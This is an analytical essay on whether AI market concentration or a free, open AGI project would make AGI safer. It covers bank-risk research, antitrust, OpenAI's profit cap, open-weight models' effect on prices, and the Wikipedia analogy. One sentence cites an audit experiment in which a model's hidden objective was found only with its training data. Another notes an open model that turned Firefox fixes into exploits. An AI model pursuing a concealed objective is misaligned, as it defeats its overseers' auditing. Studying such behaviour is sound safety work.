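Suppose a business borrows $100 from a bank and can choose between a project that returns $120 for certain and one that returns $130 half the time and nothing otherwise. At 5% interest it owes $105, so it would keep $15 from the safe project and an average of $12.50 from the risky one. At 15% it owes $115, so it would keep $5 from the safe project and an average of $7.50 from the risky one. The higher rate makes the risky project more attractive than the safe one, and if the business chooses it, the bank loses its money half the time.

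*Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Al Jalal, 2006) tested the two theories on about 2,500 American banks and on banks in 134 non-industrialised countries. In both samples, banks in more concentrated markets were more likely to fail. *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents* (De Nicolò, 2025) studied American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2023 and found that higher franchise value predicted less capital and a greater risk of insolvency, the opposite of Keeley's result.

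The research on banks as a whole supports neither side strongly. *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Havránek and Žigraiová, 2015) combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found that competition and stability had little connection, and that results depended on how researchers defined the two terms. Citing Keeley alone as proof that monopoly makes companies careful is therefore selective.

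Owners of AI companies probably also take fewer risks when they have more to lose, but AGI offers a much larger prize than a risky loan. If the gamble in the first banking example paid 2,000 instead of 20, the bank would take it unless its franchise was worth at least 1,990. A developer that believed it was close to AGI might consider its present business trivial by comparison. Its investors also can't lose more than they invested, unless the disaster harms them personally, while everyone else could lose far more.

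Boyd and De Nicolò's mechanism applies less well to AGI because AI companies do not depend on borrowers. A loose parallel is customers who cannot afford a monopolist's safe AGI and use a cheaper, less safe one. The banking statistics do not apply at all. Almost 100 American banks failed in an average year of the 1980s, which gave researchers many failures to compare, but nobody has a similar record for AGI.

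Demsetz and colleagues point out that banks must put up some of their owners' money, which they lose if the bank fails. Governments could similarly require AI developers to hold reserves against accidents. Franchise value can also come from efficiency and good customer relationships, so a company can have something to lose without being a monopolist.

### The AI market in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still lead the field. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in November (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, 2026). The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers.

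Revenue is growing fast enough to tempt newcomers. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July, meaning they would earn that much in a year at their current rate. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a March report that OpenAI alone had passed $25 billion.

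Competing at the frontier costs billions of dollars. For 2026 Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). These plans total as much as $740 billion, though not all of it is for AI. A newcomer can rent computing power instead of building data centres, but it still needs very rich investors. In February OpenAI raised $110 billion from investors including Amazon and the chip company NVIDIA, and Anthropic raised $30 billion.

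Some barriers to entry are hard to overcome even with money. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the International Energy Agency found that slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment were holding back data centres. Skilled researchers are scarce too. Goldstein and Salib mention rumours that Meta offered some of its rivals' engineers $100 million each.

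### Whether some market power in AI is good

Simon Goldstein, who also co-wrote *The Polarity Problem*, and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that the cost of training AI will not lead to a monopoly. A *natural monopoly* is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two, such as a railway line between two towns. AI resembles one because training a model is expensive and answering another question is cheap. But training costs create a natural monopoly only if they are large compared with the market. Goldstein and Salib describe a market in which $1 billion of training and $5 billion of running costs bring in over $10 billion, which leaves room for several firms.

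Goldstein and Salib also expect cheap imitators to keep appearing. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, a rival could match a $1 billion model for $125 million two years later. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, the best model of 2023, and in late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better one for just over $5 million. Critics object that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the cost of the research behind the model, but Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure does too.

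Capability also rises slowly with computing power. If it grew with the tenth root of computing power, for example, doubling capability would take 1,024 times as much computing power, and a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would still reach 79% of the leader's capability.

Some economists fear that the company with the most users will collect the most data, improve its models fastest and attract still more users. Goldstein and Salib doubt this because developers now improve models mainly by training them on problems that engineers set, so user data matters much less. Customers also prefer different products for different tasks, so several companies can survive even if one has the best model on average.

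Goldstein and Salib's defence of market power builds on work by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2025. Goldstein and Salib take this work to show that innovation is fastest when firms face enough competition to need new products but not so much that they cannot profit from them. They think AI may be close to this point, because about four leading firms can earn high profits for a few months before imitators force them to innovate again. They suggest that even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, the best response might be "nothing, at least for now".

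They are sympathetic to fears of human extinction but treat them as a separate question from market power. The two are hard to separate because the short lead that drives companies to innovate also leaves them little time for testing, as in the example of the two-month delay. An arrangement that produces new models as fast as possible is good only if people can make those models safe just as fast.

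A market can also be competitive in Goldstein and Salib's sense while one company holds overwhelming power. Imitators that are six months behind keep prices down for most customers. But if capability doubled every month, the leader's newest AGI would be 64 times as capable as theirs, and the leader might not sell it at all.

Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which four AI companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue, but competition holds each company's profit to 1% of revenue, or $100 billion. A company that adopted a safety measure on its own would lose its entire profit if the measure raised its costs by just over 1%. A rule that applied to all four would be much easier to bear, since they could all raise their prices. Safety therefore depends more on such rules when the market is more competitive.

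### The case for antitrust action

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that governments should act now because AI has the features of a natural monopoly and an established monopolist would resist regulation later. Goldstein and Salib report that the two scholars' proposals include regulating prices and quality as governments do for electricity companies, funding competitors, and giving users a share of the profits.

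The case for action is stronger for the developers' suppliers than for the developers themselves. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* warns that companies which already dominate chips, cloud computing or operating systems could take over AI as well. They could refuse to supply rivals, sign exclusive contracts, or require customers who buy one product to take another. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, also worry that firms may extend their power from one layer of the industry to the next.

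This argument holds even if Goldstein and Salib are right about the models, because a cheap training method is useless to a newcomer that cannot get chips. NVIDIA and Amazon both have stakes in OpenAI, so two important suppliers have a reason to favour it. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave these connections out of their analysis, and they agree that the chip and cloud markets look more concentrated than the market for models.

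Antitrust enforcement need not slow innovation. Baker (2007) argues in *Beyond Schumpeter vs. Arrow* that it encourages innovation, despite the long dispute between followers of the two economists. Safety is an even better reason to act early, because a court may be unable to break up a company once it has a dominant AGI.

Breaking up a leading developer could be dangerous. In the racing model, a leader's precautions depend on its lead, and splitting it into two equal companies would leave neither with any lead. Preventing suppliers from choosing the winner would be less abrupt, but it would also bring more developers to the front of the race.

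Regulating a single AGI developer the way governments regulate electricity companies would avoid a race and place officials close to its work. Goldstein and Salib think this would be a disaster because nobody can predict which research will succeed, and only competition lets many companies try different ideas. But some people who fear AGI want the slower progress that a monopoly would bring. They worry more that the developer would come to control its regulators.

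### How competition law can hinder safety agreements

If several developers remain, they may want to agree on precautions that none can afford alone. Competition law makes this risky because companies often profit from agreeing to sell less. Suppose two developers each make $2 billion a month in profit from their current models, and releasing their next models would start a price war that ended those profits. Delaying the releases by six months would preserve $12 billion in profit for each developer. A judge could not easily tell whether they had paused to protect the public or their profits.

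The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a good motive is not a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

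In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers could similarly agree to do no more safety work than one another and call the agreement a common standard.

Developers can usually warn one another about a dangerous fault or develop tests together with little legal risk, as long as they do not discuss prices or commercial plans. An agreement to delay releases, limit capability or boycott a careless rival is much harder to defend legally. OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a leading project and start helping it would have raised the same problem.

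In February 2026, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department asked for public comment on new guidance for collaboration between competitors. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, replied that such collaboration can increase competition, especially in AI. Clearer guidance could encourage joint safety work, but companies still could not be sure a court would accept a joint pause. A law ordering every developer to pause would avoid this uncertainty, because each would be obeying the government rather than an agreement with its rivals.

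### Why OpenAI gave up its profit cap

OpenAI has explained its structure in terms of how many AGI projects there would be. From 2019 it capped what investors in its commercial arm could earn, with a limit of 100 times their investment for the first investors. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company.

In a May 2025 letter to employees, Sam Altman wrote that ordinary shares would replace this arrangement (OpenAI, 2025). He said the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in "a world of many great AGI companies".

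Suppose, to use invented figures, that under a cap investors receive the first $1 trillion of profit and the nonprofit receives the rest. If OpenAI became dominant and made $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $4 trillion under the cap, or $1.25 trillion if it instead owned a quarter of the shares. If competition held the profit to $500 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the cap, but $125 billion from the shares.

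Altman's explanation is reasonable but incomplete. If rivals were certain to keep profits below the cap, it would cost investors nothing. They would object to it only if they saw some chance of profits above it, which are most likely if OpenAI becomes dominant after all. Altman also had a practical motive. He called the old structure complex and wrote that the company needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions.

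OpenAI completed the change that October. According to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the nonprofit kept control and received shares worth about $130 billion, with more to come if the company's value reached a set level. The nonprofit now has a claim on OpenAI's profits even if OpenAI has many competitors, but the public no longer has the cap that would have limited how much investors could take from a monopoly on AGI.

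## Whether a free, open AGI project would keep competitors out

New developers enter a market because they hope to make money. If an AGI were already free to everyone, that hope might disappear, and the race to build AGI might end for lack of investors. People often credit Wikipedia with doing this to commercial encyclopedias.

### The 2012 proposal

A commenter in *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, the LessWrong thread about the investment in Vicarious, proposed that volunteers build an AGI as open-source software, which anyone may read, copy and change. If they finished first, companies would face "a niche that's already filled for free" and could succeed only with an AGI so much better that people would pay for it. Another comment in the thread describes such a venture, from an investor's view, as high-risk with a low return.

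The proposer expected an open project to be safer because people who understood the dangers could influence it, and because volunteers would listen to warnings more readily than "a risk-taking capitalist". It might also be faster, because volunteers would be willing to merge their projects while companies would work separately. A company rushing to meet deadlines might write such poor code that it had to recall its product and start again.

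Competition could make the volunteers rush too. The proposer suggested that when a company was about to release a closed AGI, the project would tell customers that a free and thoroughly tested one was on its way. The proposer expected many of them to wait, which would give the volunteers time to finish their tests. Publicizing any alarming results would also warn the public about AGI in general.

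A quicker version of the plan would require only the threat of a free AGI project. Organisers would ask open-source programmers, such as those who work on the Firefox browser, to promise to switch to working on AGI if a company started a project without proper safeguards. They could then tell the company that 100,000 programmers would build a safer competitor and give it away, so the company would have to take safety precautions to protect its investment. The proposer thought the threat would need clear safety standards, a feasible plan and a public page where programmers explained why they were serious about their promise.

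Threatening to build a free AGI has an advantage over building one, because a company can escape the threat by being careful. Once built, a free AGI would take customers from careful and careless companies alike.

But the volunteers' project would deter competitors only if investors believed it could succeed. Suppose a company's AGI would cost $10 billion to build and would earn $30 billion if no free one appeared and nothing if one did. The company should go ahead unless it thinks the volunteers have more than a two-thirds chance of success. Few investors would think their chances were that high now that frontier AI requires enormous computing power. To raise $10 billion, 100,000 volunteers would have to give $100,000 each.

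The proposer argued that thieves would steal a closed AGI almost at once, so every open-source programmer should have an editable copy of a friendly one. One participant in the thread objected that ordinary software is a poor guide to AGI, which they compared to a program that fits on a floppy disk and turns any laptop into a nuclear bomb. They were unwilling to hand out such a program just because somebody would steal it anyway, and they expected AGI to be more useful for attack than for defence.

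The proposer accepted that AGI could be that powerful and concluded that everyone should therefore have it, so that citizens, governments and criminals would restrain one another, as nuclear powers do.

This answer undermines the original plan. If every programmer has an editable copy, any of them can start a rival version. A free AGI might then keep investors out of the market, but it would not stop programmers from building competitors.

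### A small model of entry

Suppose a company is considering selling a better AGI than one that is already free. It can charge each user at most what the improvement is worth to them. If there are *N* users and the improvement is worth *v* to each, the company can earn at most *N* × *v*. It enters if this is more than its fixed cost, *F*.

The table applies the model to 100 million users. All the figures are illustrative, and the model ignores running costs.

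| How the company builds its AGI | Advantage per user | Most it can earn | Fixed cost | Does it enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | $240 | $24 billion | $10 billion | Yes |
| From scratch | $60 | $6 billion | $10 billion | No |
| On the free project's code | $60 | $6 billion | $0.5 billion | Yes |

Making an AGI project free and open removes most of the reward for competing with it, but also makes it easier to enter the market. A company that starts from scratch needs an advantage worth more than $100 a user, but an advantage worth $5 a user is enough if the company can build on the open code.

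A free AGI can even increase a competitor's return on each dollar invested. Suppose users would pay $1,000 each for an AGI if no free one existed. A company that built one from scratch would then earn $10 for every dollar of fixed cost. If it instead used the free AGI's code and added an advantage worth $60 to each user, it would earn $12 per dollar. Its total profit would fall from $90 billion to $5.5 billion, however, so the open project would discourage companies seeking very large profits and attract those that can afford only a small investment.

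Those small companies would also compete with one another. If ten of them made the same improvement to the open code, none could charge much for it. They would do better to serve different kinds of customers, which would produce many modified AGIs instead of one.

Users also differ in what they need. Suppose 95 million are content with the free AGI and 5 million would pay $3,000 each for a better one. A company could earn $15 billion from the second group and would enter even if it had to start from scratch. To keep all competitors out, the free AGI would have to satisfy the most demanding customers, such as banks and research laboratories, which are likely to want the most powerful systems.

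### A free service or published weights

An AGI can be free without being open. An organisation could run it on its own computers and let everybody use it for free, while keeping the model's trained parameters, or weights, secret. It could instead publish the weights so that anyone with suitable hardware could run the AGI.

| | Free service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| What a rival can charge for | Only its advantage over the service | Only its advantage over the published model |
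| A rival's cost of entry | Still high | Much lower |
| Who pays to run the AGI | The organisation | Each user |
| Dangerous requests | The organisation can refuse them | Users can remove the safeguards |
| A faulty version | The organisation can withdraw it | Copies remain in use |

The free service suits the 2012 plan better because it removes the reward for competing without giving rivals the AGI itself. Rivals might still train their own models on its answers, which would lower their costs somewhat. But the service would be expensive. If serving each of 100 million users cost $50 a year, the organisation would need $5 billion a year before paying for any research. It would also control an AGI that everyone else depended on, the kind of power OpenAI's founders feared in 2017.

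Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of openness. He thinks sharing safety methods is clearly good, as long as this does not reveal too much else, and that openness about goals and governance is generally welcome. He is much more worried about sharing source code. A project could therefore publish its plans and safety research, keep its weights secret and offer the AGI as a free service.

An open project could also publish everything now and become secretive later. Bostrom sees some sense in this, because today's discoveries will probably have spread anyway by the time AI becomes really dangerous. But if a project can close at any time, others can't rely on it to share AGI. Meta, for example, published the weights of its leading models for years, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists Meta's Muse Spark of April 2026 as available only through the company's own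 service.

### Public scrutiny

In *Open Source AI*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard makes a political argument for publishing the design. He says that people who build superintelligent machines act on behalf of all humanity, much as officials act for voters, even if the law does not recognise this. They will be strongly tempted to serve themselves, and the usual protection against corrupt representatives is to let everyone see what they do.

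His technical argument is that nobody can guarantee that an AI will remain friendly, so as many intelligent people as possible should look for its flaws. Goertzel and Pitt quote a programmers' saying in support: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." They also doubt that secrecy keeps an AGI out of the wrong hands, because outsiders might seize a closed project by force or a member might defect with the design.

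Bostrom suggests that outsiders may help more with safety than with capability. A developer may not notice that it has overestimated its AI's safety, whereas it will soon find out if it has overestimated what the AI can do. Outsiders may also be more willing to work on safety because everyone benefits from it. An exceptionally unselfish team might do better without outside help, though Bostrom warns that most teams will believe they are exceptional.

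These arguments are weaker for language models than for ordinary software, because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code. Outsiders can test published weights, but in the experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, auditors needed the training data to find a hidden objective. Many developers who publish weights do not publish their training data.

Hibbard admitted that openness might help malicious or incompetent people build harmful AIs. He wanted good and competent people to build better AIs first, and those AIs to stop the harmful ones. He expected progress to be gradual enough for the public to respond, and thought democratic governments would win the race with an open design because they had the most resources. But dictatorships could use the same design, so the democracies' lead would have to come from something other than the design, such as computing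 power.

His evidence that openness brings out the best in people is his experience of releasing his own scientific visualisation programs, the first in 1989. His fears about publishing them never came true. He calls this evidence anecdotal, and it has little bearing on AGI because a malicious user can do hardly any harm with a program that draws scientific data in three dimensions.

### Forks and the pace of the race

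Unlike users of a closed AGI, users of open software can escape a bad owner by making a *fork*, an independent version built from a copy of the project. In 2010, many developers of the free office suite OpenOffice left because they distrusted its new owner, Oracle, and continued their work as LibreOffice.

A fork can give people better software, but it does not stop others from running dangerous software. Nobody who switched to LibreOffice had to worry about what other people's copies of OpenOffice might do. With AGI, one reckless group could harm everyone, including those who chose a safer version. The safer version might help them defend themselves, but only if defence is not much harder than attack.

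Publishing an almost finished AGI also lets many groups decide when to launch it. Suppose each group with a copy has an independent 5% chance of launching it before it is safe. The chance that at least one does is 64% with twenty groups and 92% with fifty.

Openness also narrows the leader's advantage over its rivals. Bostrom considers this the main danger of openness, because the leader then has less time to pause. But he also thinks openness could make the race less intense, because developers who expect to share fully in the benefits of AGI, whoever builds it, have less reason to put speed before safety.

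The racing model can combine the two effects because, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams. A lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1 give a safety of 0.2. If openness halves the lead and reduces enmity to 0.4, safety rises to 0.25, but if enmity falls only to 0.8, safety drops to 0.125. In this model, openness improves safety only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. If the project can withdraw its promise, the promise may not reduce enmity much.

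### When free inventions replace paid ones

Gilles Saint-Paul's *Growth Effects of Non Proprietary Innovation* (2002) models an economy in which philanthropists give away their inventions while companies sell theirs. Products based on the free inventions sell at cost, and companies add a markup to their own. Each invention of either kind makes the next one cheaper to develop.

Because free products are cheaper, consumers spend a smaller share of their income on paid ones. Companies then earn less from inventions, so they invest less in them. Free inventions always speed up growth in the short run, but in the long run the economy may lose more paid inventions than it gains free ones. In an extreme case, companies stop inventing altogether.

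Whether free inventions can raise long-run growth depends partly on how profitable paid products are. If *μ* is the price of a paid product divided by its cost, they can do so only if

μ + μ^(−μ/(μ − 1)) > 2.

With a markup of 40%, the left side is about 1.71, so free inventions slow growth. They can speed it up only if the markup is at least about 73%, and even then a high interest rate may prevent this. In one of Saint-Paul's numerical examples, growth is 1% a year without philanthropists. His equations imply that adding philanthropists equal to 0.1% of the workforce would reduce growth by about 0.04 percentage points.

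In an extension of the model that is closer to the 2012 proposal, philanthropists may produce a free version of something a company already sells. If the free version is 80% as good, the company can charge at most 25% more than its costs. Companies that can choose what to invent will then avoid anything with a free version and develop something new. This supports the claim that a free AGI would discourage companies from selling a similar one, but the new product they develop instead might be a more powerful and more dangerous AI.

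Saint-Paul treats the loss of paid inventions as a drawback, while anyone who wants to end the race would welcome it. But free AI would speed up progress first and slow it later, and a dangerous AGI could arrive before the slowdown.

The model probably also exaggerates how much a free AGI would discourage companies, because in it a free invention lowers the cost of later ones no more than a paid invention does. Published AI code helps a rival much more than a secret product does, as in the entry model, where the cost falls from $10 billion to $0.5 billion.

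Bostrom cites Saint-Paul but thinks a philanthropist who shares AI research openly would probably still speed up progress. He is most confident of this when the research is theoretical or improves methods, and less so when it creates a product that competes directly with commercial ones, as a free AGI would.

### What open-weight models have done to the market

Open-weight models are a partial test of these ideas. Customers can use them instead of closed models, though companies built most of the leading ones and nobody released them to end the race.

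Open-weight models have stayed fairly close to the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put their average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, with the later gap about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In hacking, the best open-weight model of October 2026 was six to seven months behind. The AI Security Institute similarly estimated a lag of four to seven months in hacking, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

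Open models may be further behind closed ones than public tests indicate. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. On either measure, closed developers still have better models to sell.

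The free models have put heavy pressure on prices. In July 2026, about 750,000 words of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable and 87 cents from DeepSeek's V4-Pro, according to *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026). Liu's *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI was cutting the prices of two models by 80% and 20%, and that Anthropic had abandoned a planned increase. Closed developers were also giving away usage. One supplier gave the customer service company Pylon about $1.6 million worth, according to 金融界's *开源模型逼AI巨头打补贴战，OpenAI和Anthropic高估值承压* (2026), an article on a Chinese investment site.

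Many customers now use both kinds of model. The same article reported that Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, gave tasks first to the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and sent only the difficult ones to Fable 5. This resembles the case in the entry model where most users are content with the free AGI but a few will pay a lot for a better one.

Spending figures show the same division. On a service run by the software company Vercel, open models processed more than a third of the text in one week of mid-2026, but Anthropic received over half the money, according to *开源AI崛起 未伤Anthropic高额支出* (2026), an unsigned article on another investment site, 中财网. The article describes a similar pattern on OpenRouter, which also offers models from many companies. These services' customers may not be typical, so this is weak evidence about the whole market.

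Investment has not collapsed either. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, and that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than supply. In July, investors still valued OpenAI and Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion each, although *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026) argued that cheap Chinese models could turn frontier AI into a low-profit business.

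That article also counted three new Chinese models in two months that came close to the American frontier. New models may cost much less to develop than the leading ones did. Li (2026), in *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*, put the training cost of leading Chinese models at roughly a tenth of their overseas rivals'. Epoch AI similarly estimates that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of the computing power of GPT-5, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored almost as well on Epoch's index but appeared over five months later.

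None of these reports describes a closed developer leaving the market. The leading developers responded to competition from free models by cutting prices, subsidising customers and selling their best models for the hardest work.

This counts against the idea that any good free model will drive companies out, but it does not test the 2012 proposal directly, because the free models were behind the best paid ones. A company with a four-month lead over the free models still has something to sell. If the best model in the world were free, a newcomer would have to overtake it before earning anything, and investors might be much more cautious. The evidence is also too recent to test Saint-Paul's long-run prediction. One would expect investment to rise in a fast-growing market even if free models were slowing the increase.

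### Builders who do not need customers

In the entry model, a rival builds an AGI to sell it. A state that wants military power does not need customers, and it will build its own AGI if it expects the advantage over its enemies to be worth more than the cost. A free AGI does not reduce the value of being ahead, since the state's enemies have it too, and published code would make the state's project cheaper.

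The proposer of the free AGI recognised a similar problem with the idea of patenting every possible AGI design and refusing to license the dangerous ones. A government that wanted military power could ignore the patents and learn from the published designs. It could also study an open AGI in secret and improve it.

In discussing bans on AI, Goertzel and Pitt argued that the American armed forces would not give up AI for planning and scheduling, because they could not use their resources effectively without it. They also argued that Wall Street firms would not give up automated trading while foreign competitors still used it. A free AGI would not satisfy either group for long, because both want something better than their opponents have.

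Releasing a free AGI might even start a new race. It would be an "AGI Sputnik moment", Goertzel and Pitt's term for an achievement that convinces the public and governments that human-level AGI is close. They expected many countries to pursue AGI eagerly after such a moment.

States would also care whether the AGI was a service or a set of published weights. A government would hesitate to depend on a service that a foreign organisation could switch off, so it would have a strong reason to build its own. If the weights were published, it could run a copy on its own computers. That might save it from starting again, but it could also adapt the copy for war. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) describes cheap open models as a threat to the American strategy of leading through frontier AI. States can therefore keep competing even when a model is free, and use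 the model to do so.

A free project that made honest competitors give up would not discourage criminals, who do not need investors either. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

### Who would correct the project's mistakes

If a free AGI kept everyone else out, people would depend on one project to find and fix its own faults. No rival would have comparable experience or a financial reason to expose its errors. Everyone would also use the same design, so a hidden flaw could affect hospitals, banks and governments at once.

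The entry model shows how a free but flawed AGI could keep out a safer one. Suppose a company could build an AGI without the free one's dangerous flaw for $10 billion. It would be worth $60 more than the free one to each of the 100 million users and would prevent $20 billion of expected harm to other people. Society would gain $26 billion, well above the cost, but the company could collect at most $6 billion from users, so it would not build the safer AGI.

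The project might repair the flaw, and with no profits at stake it would have less reason than a company to hide it. But it would have no sales to pay for the repair. Its donors might lose interest, or its volunteers might disagree about whether the flaw was real.

Published weights would make a flawed AGI easier to correct. If a critic could build the safer version from them for $0.5 billion, the $6 billion from users would more than cover the cost. A foundation might also pay for the safer version and give it away. But the same low cost would let other people build more dangerous versions, and anyone who preferred the flawed AGI could keep running it.

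The developers of a free AGI service could keep its weights secret and pay independent teams to look for faults, but they would then be choosing their own critics. A government or foundation could instead fund a second team with enough computing power to build an AGI of a different design. That team could compare the two systems and take over if the first project failed, but it would also be the kind of competitor that the free AGI was supposed to make unnecessary.

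## Wikipedia as a test of the argument

Wikipedia is the best-known free, open project to end up almost alone in its market. Anyone may read, edit and copy it for free, and few people now try to build another general encyclopedia. A free AGI might likewise end up without competitors. *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* uses the Linux operating system and the Firefox browser as examples instead, and it is unclear who first compared a free AGI with Wikipedia.

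The analogy works only if Wikipedia's competitors gave up because it was free and open, and only if AGI resembles an encyclopedia in the ways that mattered.

### How the competitors disappeared

Commercial encyclopedias were in trouble before Wikipedia opened in January 2001. Encyclopaedia Britannica sold 120,000 printed sets in 1990 but only 40,000 in 1996. Home computers were a large part of the reason. Microsoft launched Encarta, an encyclopedia on CD-ROM, in 1993 and sold it for a fraction of the price of a printed set.

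Microsoft closed nearly all of Encarta's websites on 31 October 2009. In March 2012 Britannica announced that it would stop printing its encyclopedia, 244 years after the first edition. The last edition had 32 volumes and cost $1,395, and the company had sold 8,000 of the 12,000 sets it printed. Wikipedia probably sped up both decisions, but Britannica's print sales had already fallen by two thirds before Wikipedia existed.

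Britannica also stayed in business. It earned most of its money from teaching materials, and about half a million households still paid $70 a year for its online encyclopedia. Most other readers were content with Wikipedia, which was free. The University of New Mexico's *Wikipedia and the Wisdom of the Crowd* describes a blind comparison of 42 science articles from the two encyclopedias, which *Nature* published in 2005. Experts found about four errors per article in Wikipedia and three in Britannica, a difference that few people would pay for.

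New projects did no better. Larry Sanger, one of Wikipedia's founders, opened Citizendium to the public in March 2007. Contributors had to use their real names, and experts approved finished articles. By 2011 it had roughly 15,000 articles, while the English Wikipedia had more than three million. Google opened Knol in July 2008 and let authors share advertising revenue from their articles, but closed it in 2012. Knol is stronger evidence than Citizendium that Wikipedia kept rivals out, because Google had plenty of money and ran the search engine that most readers used.

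### Why the copies failed

A competitor did not have to write its own articles. Wikipedia's rules allow forks, as the British magazine Prospect notes, so anyone can start with the whole text. But the copy starts going out of date immediately unless people keep editing it. In *wikipedia at 25*, the writer Anil Dash (2026) recalls meeting Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales in the project's early years and telling him that the hard part would be getting people to contribute.

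Volunteers prefer to write where people will read their work, and readers prefer articles that volunteers keep current. Suppose one reader in 10,000 becomes a regular editor, and an encyclopedia needs 5,000 regular editors to stay up to date. An encyclopedia with 100 million readers has twice as many editors as it needs. A copy that starts with equally good text but attracts only a million readers gets 100 editors, so its articles go out of date and its readers return to the original. The copy would need 50 million readers to survive.

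The most successful early fork avoided this problem because its editors moved with the text. In February 2002 a group of volunteers left the Spanish Wikipedia, partly because they feared that it would carry advertising. They copied its articles to a server at the University of Seville and called the new project Enciclopedia Libre. It had more articles than the Spanish Wikipedia until 2004. Wikipedia had few readers in 2002, so the volunteers lost little by leaving. Later that year Wikipedia moved from a ".com" to a ".org" address, and it has never sold advertising. The fork may have influenced that policy, though it is hard to say how much.

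By 2011 the time for such a move seemed to have passed. David Gerard, a longtime Wikipedia volunteer, wrote in a blog post that year, *Single point of failure*, that nobody could be "a better Wikipedia than Wikipedia" any longer. He thought others could still specialise in one subject, adopt different rules or carry on as a small group for their own satisfaction. One reader who commented on the post doubted that even an exact copy could attract enough eager editors.

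Gerard wrote that monopoly had never been a goal for Wikipedia and was "quite a bad thing". He wanted a serious competitor but expected one to emerge only by "blindsiding" Wikipedia, which meant exploiting a structural flaw that Wikipedia could not easily fix. Another reader thought general encyclopedias were unnecessary because search engines could already find better information on specialist sites.

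### A rich competitor

Fourteen years later, on 27 October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, a competing encyclopedia that did not need volunteers because xAI's language model Grok writes and edits it. xAI had raised billions of dollars from investors. Musk had called Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda" (Triedman and Mantzarlis, *What did Elon change?*, 2025). He wanted an encyclopedia with a different outlook, so the fact that Wikipedia was free did not deter him.

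Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded 883,858 articles, almost the entire site, within three days of the launch. Of these, 56% carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia under its free licence. These articles had an average similarity to Wikipedia's of 0.90, where 1 means identical, and the rest averaged 0.77. One article without the notice, on an Indian power station, reproduced a grammatical error from Wikipedia.

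Grokipedia began with about 12% as many articles as the English Wikipedia, but they covered popular subjects. The matching Wikipedia articles received about 69% of that site's page views. An entrant could therefore serve most of the demand with a small share of the articles.

Grokipedia's sources were often worse than Wikipedia's. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors had blacklisted, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia's articles. The blacklist is not a neutral standard, and Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial arm. However, outside ratings of reliability also favoured Wikipedia.

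The evidence on scholarly sources is less consistent. Of the 100 websites that Grokipedia cited most, 19 were academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's top 100. But *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) found that scholarly and news sources made up a smaller share of citations in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, both in 1,000 heavily revised articles and in 200 articles on core topics collected in September 2026. Shares of citations are the better measure because a count of top websites doesn't show how often an encyclopedia cites each one.

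Few people use Grokipedia. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) cites an estimate of 6.7 million visits in June 2026. Another analysis found that AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times, compared with about 25 million times for Wikipedia.

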